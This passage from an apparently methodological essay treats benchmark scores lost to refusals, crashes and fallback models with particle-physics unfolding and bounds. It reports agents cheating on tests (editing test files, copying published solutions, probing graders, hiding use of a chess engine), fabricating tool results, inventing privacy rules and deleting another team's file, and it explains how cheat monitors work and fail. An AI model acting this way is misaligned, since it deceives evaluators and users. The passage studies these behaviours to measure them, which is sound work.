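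*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) studies a different kind of selection, but it provides a test in which the true value is known. Pan and Pan gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the language model GLM-5.3, and then a second version of each with one intermediate value changed. The model solved 50.7% of the changed versions. Using only problems that the model had first solved in their original form, as some researchers do, left 515 problems and raised the figure to 58.1%.

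Pan and Pan then tried to recover the true 50.7% from those 515 problems alone. They sorted the problems into seven bins by number of operations and weighted each bin by the inverse of the share of its problems that remained. This lowered the estimate to 55.5%, removing about a third of the error. When they used a smooth curve fitted to the shares instead of each bin's own share, the estimate was 56.4%.

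The weights removed so little of the selection effect because selection also occurred within the bins. Of the 123 problems with eight operations, 44 remained, and the model solved the changed versions of 22 of them (50%). Across all 123, it solved the changed versions of 51 (41%). The number of operations was also only a rough guide to difficulty, since the model did better on changed problems with eleven operations than on those with three.

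This is a hard test for weighting, because Pan and Pan dropped problems according to the model's success on a nearly identical problem. A filter based only on the question should correlate less with whether the model would have solved the problem. But the bins looked sensible, and an evaluator with only the 515 problems would have had no sign that two-thirds of the error remained.

### Refusals by subject and by harness

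In practice, refusals cluster strongly by type of item. LatchBio ran Claude Fable 5.1 on its full set of biology benchmarks in September 2026 and recorded 10,552 attempts. The model refused nearly all tasks on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks and every long-horizon task. It answered only 7 of 100 on the TxBench-PP benchmark.

Within biology, refusals depended on the subject. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about pathogens, such as how viruses escape immunity or how bacteria resist drugs. It also almost always refused some less obviously risky work on the human genome, such as assessing how variants affect a patient's response to drugs. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as mice and zebrafish, and it seldom refused to write analysis code. It also answered genomic questions that required counting but no interpretation.

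An evaluator who put all of biology in one bin would therefore be using answers about mice and zebrafish to estimate how the model does on viruses. Separate bins for pathogens, human genetics and model organisms would be better. What a filter blocks can also change, so efficiencies measured on one version may be wrong for the next. When Anthropic retrained the biology classifier for the earlier Fable 5, it aimed to allow more harmless work while still blocking harmful and dual-use research, so the purpose of a task may matter more than its field.

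The harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, also made a large difference. On SpatialBench-Verified, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Anthropic's Claude Code. It also refused more often in Pi on every other benchmark LatchBio tested. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, refused more often in Claude Code on all the benchmarks outside biosecurity. An evaluator should therefore calculate efficiencies separately for each combination of model and harness.

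The evaluator can also use the gap between harnesses to check the assumption that losses are random within a bin. If both harnesses ran the same problems once each, at least 32.5% of the problems got a refusal in Pi and an answer in Claude Code. The evaluator can compare Claude Code's score on those problems with its score on the problems that got an answer in both. A clear difference within a bin would suggest that Pi's losses were not random there. The check isn't perfect, because the harness may also affect how well the model works.

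The timing of refusals also matters. On the biosecurity benchmarks, most came almost immediately, so LatchBio suspects that a classifier reading the input caused them. Such a classifier cannot react to an answer the model has not yet written, although it may still block harder questions more often. The mid-analysis refusals on the other benchmarks are more worrying because they may depend on whether the model was heading for the right answer. In 40% of them, it had already opened a common type of biological data file. The assumption behind the weighting is therefore easier to believe on the biosecurity benchmarks, but hardly any scored items remain there to weight.

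### An agent study that lost 84 runs

Crashes can cluster just as strongly as refusals. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested what AI agents tell a user when a tool fails without an error message. The agents had to look up data such as account balances and medical records, but Singh replaced every result with an empty, incomplete or garbled one. An agent could admit the failure, invent a privacy rule to explain it, or treat the useless result as real data, which Singh calls fabrication. Singh ran each of four models 120 times, with 30 runs for each of four kinds of faulty result.

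Singh excluded 84 of the 480 runs, 66 because the agent reached a limit on repeated steps and 18 because it called a tool incorrectly. The condition with an unfamiliar error code accounted for 37 of these exclusions. Singh kept 69% of the runs in that condition, compared with 87% in the other three. Such clustering would be very unlikely to occur by chance (p = 0.001 in Singh's test).

The losses were even more uneven between models:

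| Model | Runs scored, out of 120 | Fabrication rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 120 | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 117 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63 | 74.6% |

The fabrication rate was 56.6% over the 396 scored runs. Weighting each model equally, as planned, raises it to 58.4%, because the model that lost the most runs also fabricated the most. This small correction takes no extra effort.

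Weighting by model doesn't correct for the losses within each model's runs. Singh argues that the clustering does not confound comparisons between models because the GPT models had no exclusions. However, the results include only 117 of GPT-4o-mini's runs, and a comparison is most at risk when one model loses nearly half its runs and another loses none. At most 3 of the 37 exclusions with the unfamiliar error code can have come from GPT-4o-mini, so the two Llama models lost at least 34 of their 60 runs in that condition.

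Singh attributes these losses to the Llama models retrying repeatedly when they met the strange code. An agent that keeps retrying has in some sense noticed that something is wrong, and might have been less likely to present the result as real data than one that stopped after the first attempt. If so, the surviving runs overstate the Llama models' fabrication rate in this condition, even within a bin limited to one model and one kind of fault. They could also understate it, and there is no way to tell which from the scored runs.

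### Bins with no scored items

If a bin has no scored items, k_s/m_s is 0/0 and the formula fails. This can easily happen with a strict filter. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions with the earlier Fable 5.

D'Agostini sets the estimated count for a cause to zero if its efficiency is zero, because the experiment is not sensitive to that cause. He calculates the total number of events by adding up the estimates for all the causes, so a cause with zero efficiency adds nothing to the total. An evaluator, however, starts with a fixed total number of items and has to decide whether that total should still include the items in the empty bin.

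Suppose that 20 of the 40 life-science items in the example are about viruses, and that the filter blocked all of them. The ten scored items, five of them correct, then all come from the other 20. The evaluator has three options:

| Treatment of the virus items | Score | Items covered |
|---|---|---|
| Merge them with the other life-science items | 68% | All 100 |
| Leave them out of the claim | 72.5% | 80 |
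| Count them as failed | 58% | All 100 |

Little and Vartivarian expect that survey researchers would usually merge an empty cell with another. Doing so here gives the original 68% again, but the evaluator is then assuming, without any answers about viruses, that the model does as well on them as on the rest of life science.

Leaving the items out follows D'Agostini's rule fully, since they disappear from both the count and the total. The resulting 72.5% is an estimate of how accurate the model would be on the other 80 items if it refused none of them, and the evaluator has to describe it that way. Counting the items as failed adds nothing to the count but keeps the total at 100. The resulting 58% is hard to interpret, because refusals about viruses count as wrong answers while the other refusals are replaced by an estimate of how the model would have answered. An evaluator who wants refusals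 to count as failures should count them that way in every bin and report the 53%.

Physicists outside the MicroBooNE team also leave poorly measured regions out of their results. In a study with realistic simulated data, T2K physicists unfolded events over the whole range of proton momentum but reported some results only above 450 MeV. In a measurement of Z bosons, the ATLAS team unfolded events with a momentum above 190 GeV but published results only above 200 GeV, because some events near the edge end up on the wrong side of it. Canelli and colleagues describe both as ways of handling events that the detector records poorly or places on the wrong side of a cut. For Fable 5.1, an evaluator could report the score on tasks about model organisms, which the model never refused, without claiming anything about pathogens.

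A bin with very few scored items is nearly as bad as an empty one, and easier to overlook because the formula still returns a number. When response depended strongly on the cell, 10% to 13% of Little and Vartivarian's simulated surveys had a cell with no respondents, and many more must have had a cell with only one or two. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* marks an estimate as unavailable if any estimated response probability is below 0.001, instead of capping the extreme weights without reporting it. That threshold is too low for most benchmarks, since any bin of fewer than 1,000 items passes it with just one scored item.

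TxBench-PP would pass easily, with an efficiency of 0.07 and a weight of about 14 for each answer. But if Fable 5.1 had got 5 of its 7 answers right, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 36% to 92%, even if the 7 tasks were typical of the 100. LatchBio found it difficult to compare Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 numerically, because the samples were small and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty, so it described individual tasks instead.

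## The extra bin for fake events

Weighting by type of item makes up for scores missing from the log, but it assumes that the tested model earned the recorded scores. If a second model answered some items, or an agent found the solution on the internet, the log contains points that the tested model did not earn, and the weights multiply them. Physicists deal with unwanted events by adding one more cause to the list.

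### An extra cause

D'Agostini's method divides every measured event among the listed causes. If some events came from another source, such as cosmic rays, the method still assigns them to the listed causes and overestimates how common those causes are. D'Agostini therefore proposed in 1995 that physicists treat these background events as the effects of one more cause, with its own prior probability and its own column in the table of probabilities. The calculation is otherwise unchanged, and its result includes an estimated number of background events. In 2010 D'Agostini added that physicists can use a separate cause for each source of background, and that the amount of background is sometimes interesting in itself.

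Imagiro, Wynne's unfolding software, also handles fake events by adding an extra bin to the prior and an extra column to the table. Missed events have a cause but no measurement, so they need an extra effect instead, D'Agostini's trash bin.

Some physicists remove the fakes before unfolding. *Measurements of ZZ production with the ATLAS detector* (2018) subtracts the estimated background from the measured counts, then divides by a correction for fakes. An evaluator could do the same by dividing 70 passes by 70/60 to get 60, but would need to know beforehand that one pass in seven was fake.

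The extra cause is most useful when background events look different from the events of interest. Suppose a physicist sorts events into 20 energy bins and knows that cosmic rays end up mostly in the lowest three. The physicist can estimate the number of cosmic rays from the excess in those three bins. A benchmark usually has only two bins for scored items, correct and incorrect, which makes fakes much harder to recognize.

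### Which benchmark scores are fake

A refusal is a missed event, so it doesn't belong in the fake bin. An evaluator who put it there would subtract points that the model never received.

The fake bin is for scores that should not be in the tested model's record. Fallback answers are the easiest to find, since the log records which model wrote them. Passes gained by cheating are harder to find, because an agent that edits the test file or looks up the answer gets the same mark as one that solves the problem. Empty output can also earn a grade, as when a run crashes before the first command and passes a test that checks only that the agent has not deleted certain files.

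Fakes can be failures as well as passes. When a fallback model gets an item wrong, the tested model receives a failing mark for an answer it did not give. An evaluator estimating would-be accuracy should remove that mark too.

An evaluator who removes a fake score from a benchmark then has to correct for a missed event, because every score belongs to one of the N items and removing it turns that item into a dropped item. A physicist can discard background events without this second correction because they are additional to the events she wants to count.

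### Wrong answers marked right

A wrong answer that the grader marks correct also earns an undeserved point, but it is not a fake event, because the tested model did answer and the answer has a true mark, which the grader got wrong. The equivalent in particle physics is a low-energy event that the detector measured as high-energy.

Suppose a model is marked correct on 70 of 100 items, but 10 of those marks are undeserved. If the grader accepted 10 wrong answers and made no other mistakes, the model's accuracy is 60%. If the 10 marks were instead for fallback answers, the tested model got 60 items right and 30 wrong, and how it would have done on the other 10 is unknown.

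For grader errors, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the formula given earlier for imperfect graders. It follows from the two ways an answer can be marked correct. If a is the true accuracy, and q1 (the grader's sensitivity) and q0 (its specificity) are again the probabilities that it accepts a right answer and rejects a wrong one, the expected share of answers marked correct is

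p = q1 × a + (1 − q0) × (1 − a)

Solving this equation for a gives the estimator.

A grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, values that Lee and colleagues use in their simulations, would give a score of 48% to a model with a true accuracy of 30%, and 87% to one with a true accuracy of 95%. At a true accuracy of 75%, the two kinds of error cancel out. The grader would also shrink a true gap of 10 points between two models to 6.

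The calibration sample, the human-marked answers used to estimate q1 and q0, can have a different mix of right and wrong answers from the benchmark because each rate concerns only one kind of answer. Lee and colleagues checked this by simulating a benchmark with 50% accuracy and calibration samples with accuracies from 25% to 75%. Their estimator stayed unbiased, while the three other methods that used the calibration sample became biased whenever the two accuracies differed. These results depend on the grader making mistakes at the same rates on the calibration sample and the benchmark.

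The correction makes the result less precise. If m1 right answers and m0 wrong ones are in the calibration sample, and n answers are in the benchmark, the variance of the estimate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + a² q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The corrected accuracy was 76.5% in the earlier example, with p at 75%, q1 at 95% and q0 at 90%. The standard error of this estimate is 5.9 points with 100 benchmark answers and 50 calibration answers of each kind, compared with 4.3 points for the uncorrected 75%.

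The loss is much greater with a weaker grader. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbots gave the better response, and compared its choices with human votes. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. They also tested seven judges on this task, and found that none would give a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly.

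The formula can return an impossible accuracy. If the specificity is 0.7 and the grader marks 25% of the answers correct, the estimate is −8%. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1. Their estimator is equivalent to inverting a two-by-two table of probabilities. D'Agostini considers this wrong in principle, because the inverse applies to expected counts and real counts fluctuate around them. The objection matters most for small benchmarks and poor graders.

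The methods above do not correct for fake events. If Opus 4.8 answers a question correctly and a perfect grader marks it correct, q1 and q0 are both 1, so the formula leaves the score unchanged.

### When the extra bin returns the prior

Suppose again that a model has 70 passes on 100 items. The evaluator suspects that some are fake and adds a fake cause, as Imagiro does. Honest passes always appear as passes, and so do fakes if the model cheats only when cheating works. The two columns of the table are then identical.

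By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given pass is fake equals the prior share of fakes. If an evaluator starts by assuming one fake for every six honest passes, she will assign 60 of 70 passes to the honest cause and 10 to the fake one. Using that split as the new prior gives the same result. If she has no idea and starts with equal shares, she gets 35 and 35, however many rounds she runs.

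D'Agostini noticed this limit in the 1995 tests of the method. If two causes have the same probability of producing each effect, and the physicist starts with equal priors, the method always returns equal numbers for both. D'Agostini calls this the best result the assumptions allow. In the extreme case where all the probabilities in the table are equal, the data don't change the shares of the causes from their initial values.

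Knowing that fakes sometimes fail does not help much. Suppose a benchmark records 70 passes and 30 failures, and 70% of fake scores are passes. If there are f fakes, the model must have earned 70 − 0.7f passes and 30 − 0.3f failures. Any f from 0 to 100 fits the observed counts exactly. There are three unknowns and only two counts, the same shortage of equations as with missed events. In the 1995 tests, D'Agostini used more effects than causes. An evaluator also needs more effects, and so must find something that differs between a fake pass and a real one.

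### Separating the fakes with a monitor

One possibility is a monitor, a second model that reads the log of each pass and flags signs of cheating. The monitor does not have to be perfect. Suppose it flags 80% of fakes and 5% of honest passes:

| | Honest pass | Fake pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Not flagged | 0.95 | 0.20 |

If it flags 11 of the 70 passes, and H and F are the numbers of honest and fake ones, then

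H + F = 70

0.05 × H + 0.80 × F = 11

If all 70 passes were honest, the monitor would flag 3.5 of them on average. Each fake raises the expected number of flags by 0.75, so the 7.5 extra flags imply 10 fakes and 60 honest passes. D'Agostini's procedure now reaches the same answer even from a poor prior. Starting from 35 fakes and 35 honest passes, it estimates 21 fakes after one round, then 14, 12 and 11, and settles at 10.

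Particle physicists do almost the same calculation to count fake electrons and muons, which are both leptons. They select candidates by a loose standard and again by a tight one. *Tools for estimating fake/non-prompt lepton backgrounds with the ATLAS detector* (2022) explains that if they know how often real and fake leptons meet the tight standard, they can calculate the number of fakes by counting the candidates that meet each standard. They call this the matrix method. In the benchmark example, all 70 passes meet the loose standard, and the 59 unflagged ones also meet the tight standard.

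The calculation estimates how many passes are fake without identifying which ones. On average, 8 of the 11 flagged passes are fake and 3 are honest, while 2 more fakes are among the 59 unflagged passes. Deleting the flagged passes would leave 59, which is close to the correct 60, but only because the 3 honest passes lost and the 2 fakes kept nearly offset each other. Reading the 11 flagged logs by hand would identify most of the fakes.

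The estimate of 10 fakes is also rough. Even if the monitor's error rates are known exactly, chance variation in the number of flags gives it a standard error of about 3. Uncertainty in the error rates adds to this, especially in the false alarm rate, because most of the passes are honest. Suppose the evaluator got the 5% false alarm rate by running the monitor on 100 passes known to be honest, 5 of which it flagged. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The 11 flags would imply 12 fakes if the rate were 2%, but only 5 if it were 11%.

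If the monitor flags only 2 of the 70 passes, the equations give −2 fakes. *Reformulation of a likelihood approach to fake-lepton estimation* (2021) lists negative estimates among the limitations of the matrix method. When a model rarely cheats, a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate is of little use for counting fakes, because nearly all its flags will be false.

Evaluators can measure a monitor's error rates by comparing it with human review. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems on which agents can easily cheat, for example by writing the expected test results into their programs. They tried to detect the cheating with hidden tests, checks for edited test files and language model judges, and compared the results with human review. The language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

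It can be hard to tell whether a success is fake because the task's rules are ambiguous. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, asked OpenAI's model Astra to play chess in a test of "your ability". Astra used a chess engine available on the computer in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself, and Astra used the engine in none of 5 attempts. Under the first wording, it is debatable whether the 19 wins were fake. An evaluator has to decide whether such wins count as fake before measuring how well a monitor detects fakes.

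### Cheating rates as a prior

For an evaluator without a monitor, estimating the number of fakes from someone else's measurements is little better than guessing, because the published rates vary so much. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its rates are 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Used as the share of fakes among 70 passes, the lowest of these rates would remove less than one pass and the highest would remove 44.

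Gray Swan also measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, whereas we need the share of passes that came from cheating for the fake bin. If a model cheats in 8 of 100 runs, passes all 8 and has 70 passes in total, about 11% of its passes are fake. The figure is lower if cheating seldom leads to a pass. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than tampering with a score. Faisal describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Whether that run would count as a pass depends on what the benchmark checks.

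*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) directly counts cheated passes. Kouremetis gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and had all 1,518 logs audited. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions, so the models solved 26.1% of the tasks honestly. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark.

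The rate also depended on the instructions. The strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, reduced Kouremetis's measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. For four models, though, some anti-cheating instructions made cheating more common. Models that still cheated shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system. A monitor calibrated on web searches might therefore detect a smaller share of fakes under the new instructions, and the 80% in the table would then be wrong.

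Other agents' behaviour can matter even more. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with agents that could see each other's submissions, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Of the agents told that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any submissions to see. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone would therefore be a very poor prior for agents working in a team.

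Even with an exact count of the fakes, we don't know how often the model could have passed honestly. Kouremetis's percentages correspond to about 210 passes in 506 attempts, and 78 of those passes were cheated. The 26.1% is the remaining 132 passes divided by all 506 attempts, so it counts every cheated pass as a failure. That is sensible for delivered accuracy, since the model did not do what the task asked. For would-be accuracy, the 78 attempts are missing events, because some of those models might have solved the task if they had not found a shortcut. Leaving these attempts out would give 132/428, or 31%. But models may cheat mostly on tasks they cannot solve, in which case 26.1% would be closer to the truth.

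### Fallback passes on Terminal-Bench 2.1

The evaluator does not need a monitor to identify fallback answers, because the log records which attempts had help. Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as fallbacks. The fallback models helped on 23 of 267 tasks. The score was 85.02% when assisted attempts kept their original results and 79.03% when they all counted as failures.

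The benchmark has only 89 different tasks, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026). The 267 must be three attempts at each, which UK AISI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* describes as standard for the previous version. The two percentages then correspond to 227 and 211 passes, and the other numbers follow:

| | Passed | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 alone | 211 | 33 | 244 |
| With a fallback model | 16 | 7 | 23 |
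| All attempts | 227 | 40 | 267 |

The fake correction removes the 16 assisted passes credited to Fable 5.1 and the 7 assisted failures. The evaluator must then handle these 23 dropped items as missed events. Counting them as failures gives a score of 79.0%. Leaving them out gives 211/244, or 86.5%, which is higher than the score with the fakes included because the assisted attempts had a pass rate of only 70%.

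The choice changes the ranking. On Vals AI's final leaderboard, from October 2026, Fable 5.1 placed fourth with 85.02%. It would have been third with 86.5% and tied for tenth with 79.03%. Ranking it third would be unfair, since the other models had to attempt all the tasks.

Each figure estimates would-be accuracy only under an assumption about the 23 attempts. The 86.5% figure assumes that Fable 5.1 would have passed about 20 of them, the same share as it passed alone. The published 85.02% is right only if it would have passed exactly 16, as many as it passed with help. Opus 5 scored 84.64% on the whole benchmark, so a pass rate of 70% on these attempts may mean that the blocked tasks were harder than average. But 23 attempts are too few to be sure, and they may come from as few as eight different tasks.

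When fallbacks are common, the fake correction can remove most of the data. On SRE Bench, Vals AI recorded that Fable 5.1 had help on 195 of 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with assisted passes counted and 10.69% with them treated as failures, which implies 60 and 28 passes. Removing the 32 assisted passes and 163 assisted failures leaves 67 tasks, about a quarter of the total. Fable 5.1 passed 28 of these, or 42%.

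### Tasks that two models share

So far an assisted pass has counted as entirely fake, but on Terminal-Bench and Agents' Last Exam, the tested model may have done much of the work before the fallback model took over.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains what happens to a blocked answer from the earlier Fable 5. If the model was streaming its answer (sending it piece by piece), the fallback model continues from the text already written. Otherwise, the fallback model answers that request from scratch. In both cases, it can see the earlier steps of the conversation.

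The fallback model may also handle requests that didn't need it. After a block in a non-streaming conversation, Anthropic's system sends later requests directly to the fallback model for about an hour. If a filter blocks step 10 of a 40-step task, Opus 4.8 may carry out steps 10 through 40, including many that Fable 5 could have done without a block.

An evaluator could save a copy of the agent's files when the first block occurs and run the tests on it. If the tests pass, Fable had already solved the task and the pass is not fake. If they fail, the evaluator learns little, because Fable had not finished. The item then still counts as dropped for would-be accuracy, even if Fable had done nine-tenths of the work.

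Inspect counts the fallbacks for each item, but UK AISI notes that this count includes fallbacks by the scorer. If a filter blocked the grader and another model marked the answer instead, the count would be above zero even though the tested model had answered the item itself. Inspect lists the requested model beside its replacement, so an evaluator can usually separate these cases, unless the same model is both taking the test and grading it.

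## Bounds when the efficiencies are unknown

After removing the fake scores, an evaluator may still have no good way to estimate the efficiencies if the same filter blocks the reruns, only the developer can switch it off, and some subjects have no scored items left to weight. But the counts N, m and k still limit how high or low the would-be accuracy can be.

### The lowest and highest possible scores

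Would-be accuracy is (k + u)/N, where u is the number of dropped items the model would have got right. Since u cannot be less than 0 or more than N − m,

k/N ≤ would-be accuracy ≤ (k + N − m)/N

The lower worst-case bound is the zero-filled score, which counts every dropped item as wrong, and the upper bound counts every dropped item as right. In the invented run with 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 dropped items, the bounds are 60% and 80%. The gap between them always equals the share of items dropped. The evaluator has to assume that the marks on the scored items are correct, but nothing about why the other items dropped out.

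In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, the economist Charles Manski (1989) studied the general form of this problem, in which researchers draw a random sample but observe the outcome for only some of it. The data alone cannot determine the average outcome, so the researcher has to add a restriction. Manski examined a previously unstudied one, a known minimum and maximum for the outcome, and showed that it is enough to bound the average. Benchmark items meet this condition because each is scored either 0 or 1.

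Economists now call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow a quantity to a range, but even far more data could not narrow it to a single value. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, stresses that inference always requires assumptions as well as data.

An evaluator can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions one at a time. In the earlier example, the 20 dropped items were 12 refusals, 4 timeouts and 4 items lost in a server crash. If the crash hit items at random, the model would have got about 3 of those 4 right. If the model would also have failed all 4 timed-out items even with more time, only the 12 refusals remain uncertain, and the bounds shrink to 63% and 75%. A reader who accepts only the first assumption can treat the timeouts as uncertain too, which gives bounds of 63% and 79%.

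### One efficiency ratio for every score

Every score between the bounds corresponds to one value of the efficiency ratio r, which compares how likely would-be correct and would-be incorrect items are to get a score. The corrected odds are the observed odds divided by r, so r can be recovered from any proposed score:

r = observed odds / odds of the proposed score

At the upper bound, r is k/(k + N − m), and at the lower bound it is (N − k)/(m − k). For the invented run, these formulas give the 0.75 and 2 found earlier. Between the bounds, r rises steadily as the corrected score falls.

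The counts rule out any r outside this range. An r of 3, for example, would mean that the model could get only 50 of the 100 items right, but it has already got 60 right. Within the range, the counts don't favor any value, so anyone who publishes a single corrected score has chosen an r, whether or not they mention it.

### Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench

The choice matters most when a filter blocks most of a benchmark, as happened to Claude Fable 5.1 on SRE Bench. This benchmark tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts wrote 19 programs from scratch and compiled them into 262 versions, many with protections against analysis. Each version comes with six tasks, and Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026) counts a version as fully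 solved only if the AI agent completes all six.

Fallback models helped with 195 of the 262 versions. As the earlier discussion of fake scores showed, 32 of those runs passed, and Fable 5.1 passed 28 of the 67 versions it handled by itself. These counts support several different scores:

| What the evaluator does | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every assisted run as failed | 28/262 | 10.7% |
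| Keeps the fallback models' results | 60/262 | 22.9% |
| Keeps them, but leaves out runs with no gradable result | 60/223 | 26.9% |
| Leaves out every assisted run | 28/67 | 41.8% |
| Counts every assisted run as passed | (28 + 195)/262 | 85.1% |

The first and last rows are the worst-case bounds. The 26.9% comes from Spence and colleagues, who found that 39 of Fable 5.1's runs produced nothing to grade because the model refused or its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) overflowed. They warn readers not to treat such scores as success rates over all 262 versions.

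Those 39 runs also make the count of 67 uncertain. The fallback model probably refused in most of them too, in which case they are already among the 195. But if some had no fallback, Fable 5.1 produced fewer than 67 gradable results of its own, and both its answered-only score and the upper bound are higher. In the extreme case, none of the 39 had a fallback, and Fable 5.1 passed all 28 versions for which it has a result. The rest of this section assumes that the count of 67 is correct.

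Fable 5.1's observed odds are 28 to 39, or 0.72. Dividing them by different values of r gives:

| r | Would-be accuracy | Share of the 195 assisted versions Fable 5.1 would have passed alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 85.1% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 65% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 42% |
| 1.5 | 32% | 29% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% |
| 2.4 | 22.9% | 16% |
| 3 | 19% | 12% |
| 6 | 10.7% | 0% |

Using the fallback models' results in place of Fable 5.1's amounts to assuming that r is about 2.4, meaning that 47% of the versions Fable 5.1 could solve got past the safeguards, compared with 19% of those it couldn't. Treating 10.7% as the accuracy Fable 5.1 would have had without the safeguards amounts to assuming that r is 6, meaning that the safeguards never blocked a version it could have solved.

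If a rival model scores 30% with nothing dropped, its odds are 0.43, and 0.72/0.43 is about 1.7. Fable 5.1 is better at reverse engineering only if r is below about 1.7, that is, if it would have passed at least 51 of the 195 assisted versions (26%). The answered-only score puts it well ahead of the rival and the score with fallback results puts it behind, so an evaluator who publishes only one of them decides the ranking through the value of r which that score assumes.

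### Arguing for a range of r

The share in the last column is usually easier to argue about than r itself. People who know the benchmark may have an opinion on whether Fable 5.1 could have solved a quarter of the blocked versions, but few will have one on whether r is 1.7. An evaluator can therefore choose the lowest and highest shares that seem defensible, then convert them to r.

The fallback models passed 32 of the 195 versions, which is a reasonable starting point for the lowest share. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* calls the fallback models less capable, so Fable 5.1 would probably have passed at least 32 in total, even if it failed some that they passed. If so, r is at most 2.4 and would-be accuracy is at least 22.9%.

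The highest share is harder to defend. There is some support for assuming that the blocked versions were at least as hard as the others, which would make r at least 1. Malware is a likely target for a cybersecurity filter, and it was the hardest of the benchmark's five domains for most models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which lost only 8 of the 262 versions, averaged 2.06 tasks out of 6 on malware and at least 3.57 in every other domain. If the filter blocked mainly malware, Fable 5.1 would have done worse on the blocked versions than on those it handled alone.

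But progress may also have made a block more likely. According to Anthropic, the safety checks cover everything the model reads, including files, so material the user never typed can trigger a block. An agent that takes apart a malicious program will read more suspicious material than one that makes no progress. If so, the filter would have stopped many of the most promising attempts, and r could be below 1.

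The fallback results are ambiguous. Claude Opus 5, tested alone, solved 32 of all 262 versions. The fallback models also solved 32, but out of only 195 versions, even though Anthropic's page names the older Opus 4.8 as the fallback for offensive cybersecurity requests. Either the blocked versions were unusually easy for Opus models, or Fable 5.1 had done useful work before the block. The first explanation would suggest a lower r, but under the second we could infer little about difficulty.

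An evaluator who takes the possibility of blocked progress seriously might allow r to be as low as 0.5. With the upper limit of 2.4, the would-be accuracy is then between about 23% and 59%. The upper limit is based on a comparison between models, but the lower limit is a judgment that another evaluator could reasonably reject. Even with a lower limit of 1, the range would still include the rival's 30%, so the evidence does not show which model is better. The evaluator can still report the tipping point of 1.7 so that readers with other views about the filter can reach their own conclusion.

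GPT-6-Astra's results on the same benchmark show why arguments for a value of r need caution. This OpenAI model solved 149 of the 181 versions that produced a gradable result, and frequent refusals caused much of the loss of the other 81. Its bounds are 56.9% and 87.8%. Spence and colleagues had no graded run for any of the 64 game versions or the 6 firmware versions, which account for most of the losses. GPT-5.6 Sol did not fully solve any game version. An evaluator using GPT-5.6 Sol as a reference model would conclude that GPT-6-Astra had lost mostly versions it couldn't solve, and would choose an r well above 1.

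Spence and colleagues also report internal tests without cybersecurity safeguards or a budget limit. GPT-6-Astra made four attempts at each version in those tests and failed only 126 of 1,048. Even if every failure was on a game, it passed 130 of its 256 attempts at games. The reference model would have been a poor guide to GPT-6-Astra's results in those tests.

Treating the internal score as the missing would-be accuracy would also be a mistake. GPT-5.6 Sol's 8 lost versions could have raised its public score from 30.5% to 33.6% at most, but the model scored 55.8% in the internal tests. At least 22 points of that gain must have come from something else, such as the larger budget or the different agent software. GPT-6-Astra's internal score of 88.0% is slightly above its upper bound in the public test, another sign that the conditions were not comparable.

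### Refused and unreadable verdicts

*JudgeSense* measures how often a language model used as a grader gives the same verdict when someone rewords the instructions. It reports worst-case bounds for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which declined a quarter of the task in which graders chose the more relevant of two medical passages about COVID-19.

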